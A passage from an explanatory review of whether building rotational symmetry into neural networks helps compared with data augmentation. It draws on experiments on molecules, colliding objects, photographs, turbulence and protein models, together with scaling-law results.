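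A second test measures whether orientation predicts the label, which helps explain the difference. An untrained equivariant network assigns an orientation to each example, and another network predicts the label from that orientation alone. On ModelNet40, that network reached 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On three QM9 properties, random rotation made the predictions only 2% to 5% worse, so orientation contained little useful information. Lawrence and colleagues also constructed an extreme case by rotating every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the same axis. An ordinary network then had only one direction to learn, and it outperformed an equivariant one.

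This explains why symmetry does little harm on molecules, but not why it helps. One possible reason is that small parts of a molecule appear at many angles even when whole molecules are aligned, so a symmetric network could reuse what it learns about a chemical group at one angle when the group appears at others. When Lawrence and colleagues cut the QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods of atoms, the score on the first test fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. This can't be the whole explanation, because small patches of the ModelNet40 objects also have little preferred orientation (55.6% for patches of ten points), and symmetry made performance worse there.

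The same kind of bias can affect the order of a list. An earlier project trained a language model to generate crystals written as text, and shuffling the atoms made the model worse even though their order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues' classifier distinguished shuffled lists from unshuffled ones with 95% accuracy, so the original order followed some convention that the language model could use.

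### More computation

With enough data and computation, an ordinary network might learn the symmetry anyway. Brehmer and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar structure but is equivariant under shifts, rotations and reflections. Each network saw the positions of three to ten rigid objects at two moments in a simulation of them falling and colliding, and had to predict their positions at the next moment.

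In the first experiment, fresh data were practically unlimited, and the training budget C ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best loss at each budget closely followed

1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer and

0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

By these formulas, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times as large at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 times as large at the largest. The difference between the exponents is within the statistical uncertainty, so it isn't clear that the gap is closing. A factor of two is substantial, because the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

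The second experiment fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and reduced the number of distinct scenes. The equivariant transformer's lead over the standard one grew as data became scarcer. But with augmentation and thousands of passes over the data, the standard transformer became just as data-efficient. When each scene appeared only once, augmentation made no difference.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a gap that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of message-passing network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million molecular structures. The loss fell roughly as 1/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation and the exponent γ differs for each network. The last column shows how much of the loss remains after a tenfold increase in computation.

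| Network | Rotational symmetry | γ | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | None | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Built in, using higher-degree features | 0.403 | 40% |

The networks with built-in symmetry also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of processor time. They conclude that designers shouldn't leave networks to discover symmetry themselves, especially at scale.

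Something other than rotational symmetry must account for most of the range of exponents in the table, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have that symmetry built in, yet their exponents differ more from one another than EGNN's does from the plain network's. One possible factor is how well each network describes angles. GemNet-OC's messages depend on four atoms at a time, and raising the maximum degree of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 increased its exponent. The plain network may also be a weak representative of unconstrained designs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes, but the transformer-based PET nearly matched the best equivariant potential at identifying stable materials.

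They also tried to train symmetry into the plain network. A symmetry loss computed on five rotated copies of each molecule multiplied the computation by six and left γ unchanged. In another test, the network made 100 passes over 1% of the data. It overfitted without augmentation, but with augmentation it improved at the same rate as on fresh data. The gap to eSEN still widened, so augmentation made up for the missing data but did not make the network improve faster with computation.

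### Quarter-turns in photographs

ConvNeXt-C4, the convolutional network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry, was much more accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt on small datasets but lost this advantage after pretraining. Hölzl and colleagues compared the two on nine image collections with 3,300 to 262,000 training images. When both networks started from random weights, the symmetric one was 10.26 percentage points more accurate on average and did better in all 27 paired runs. Symmetry raised accuracy from 29.1% to 57.0% on a dataset of aircraft types, but only from 83.2% to 85.0% on PCam, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue samples.

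The gain shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in the number of training images, and the fitted line reaches zero near 267,000 images. This break-even point is rough because none of the nine datasets was that large, and the largest, PCam, still showed a gain of 1.85 points where the line predicts almost none. The datasets also differ in many ways besides size. A pair of vision transformers showed a similar average gain (10.54 points) but a weaker relationship between gain and dataset size.

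Hölzl and colleagues then pretrained both networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, before training them on each of the nine tasks. ConvNeXt-C4 was now behind on all nine, by 2.84 points on average. It has only a sixth as many weights as the ordinary network, which may limit what it can learn from a large dataset. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the symmetry.

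These results are for the version of ConvNeXt-C4 whose final classifier isn't invariant. Rotating an image by a quarter-turn changed 31% of its predictions, almost as many as for the ordinary network (34%). Its symmetric layers helped it learn from few examples but did little to make its predictions reliable on rotated images. The fully invariant version was 4.97 points less accurate on average. On photographs of scenes, its accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 35.8% for the ordinary network, perhaps because knowing which way is up helps to recognise a scene.

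Training the ordinary network on copies of the images rotated by quarter turns reduced its accuracy by 7.71 points on average. The photographs in the test sets were mostly upright, so the augmented network used part of its capacity for orientations that rarely appeared in the tests. On the colliding objects, by contrast, augmentation had closed the gap when data were scarce.

ConvNeXt-C4 gained most on the aircraft photographs, where Hölzl and colleagues found the strongest preferred orientation using the classifier test from Lawrence and colleagues. It gained least on the PCam tissue samples, which had almost no preferred orientation (50.2% classifier accuracy). One might instead expect built-in symmetry to help most where all orientations are equally common. However, PCam was also the largest dataset, so its size may explain the small gain.

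### Turbulence, molecules and proteins

Results from other fields are mixed too. Simulations of turbulence can't resolve the smallest eddies, so engineers train networks to estimate their effect. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) compares several such networks. A rotation-equivariant convolutional network had a lower error than an ordinary one at every dataset size, with or without augmentation. But among networks given the flow at only a single point, the equivariant one was worse than the ordinary ones at every size. The paper attributes this to a single point containing too little information for symmetry to help. As the dataset grew, the ordinary convolutional network without augmentation caught up with the augmented one, since a large sample of turbulence already contains similar patterns in many directions.

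Gerhartz and colleagues found that, for molecules, built-in equivariance made the error fall faster as data were added. With few examples, however, an ordinary network with augmentation had the lower error. By contrast, ConvNeXt-C4's advantage was greatest on small datasets. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that a network can improve faster with more data and still be less accurate on a small dataset.

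AlphaFold 3's move to augmentation is part of a wider trend. According to Santos-Escriche and colleagues, this is mainly because augmentation performs about as well as built-in symmetry on large datasets, while being simpler and needing less compute. They list several more recent transformers for generating molecules and materials or predicting atomic forces that also use augmentation. This is good evidence that excellent results don't require built-in symmetry, but weaker evidence that removing it helped, because AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways.

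### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure computation. Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. If the equivariant transformer were ten times slower per operation, the standard one could perform ten times as many operations in the same time. That would cut its loss by a factor of about 1.9 and cancel most of the equivariant transformer's advantage.

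Better software can remove some of this overhead. ConvNeXt-C4 needs 37% fewer operations than the ordinary network, but at first it processed 1,089 images per second, compared with the ordinary network's 2,321. Its symmetric layers required many small matrix multiplications, which graphics processors handle inefficiently. After Hölzl and colleagues combined these into larger ones and tuned both networks, each processed about 2,400 images per second.

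Equivariant networks can also be harder to train. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite several reports that these networks need careful tuning, especially at large scale, and ConvNeXt-C4 needed a learning rate about three times as high as the ordinary network's. A comparison using settings developed for ordinary networks may therefore underestimate how well equivariant ones can perform.

Pretraining can replace some of what built-in symmetry provides. The datasets on which ConvNeXt-C4 gained most when trained from scratch were generally also those on which pretraining helped the ordinary ConvNeXt most (a rank correlation of 0.80). Symmetry is therefore likely to help more in fields without a large, relevant dataset to pretrain on than in photograph classification, where anyone can start from a pretrained network.

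The tasks also differ in how their outputs depend on orientation. An image label stays correct if the network's internal features change slightly with orientation, but a predicted force must rotate with the molecule. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiments on QM7b, equivariance reduced the error by 59% for the dipole vector but by only 6% for a property without a direction.

Datasets also differ in how consistently their examples are oriented. In simulations of airflow around cars, every car may face the oncoming air, so a network can safely treat forwards and sideways differently. Models of blood vessels from different patients may have no common orientation, which makes rotational symmetry more useful. But the cars' alignment is a property of the dataset. Rotating the training data cannot produce a crosswind, just as it cannot produce the tilted table under gravity, so an engineer would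 need new simulations for crosswinds whether or not the network is equivariant.
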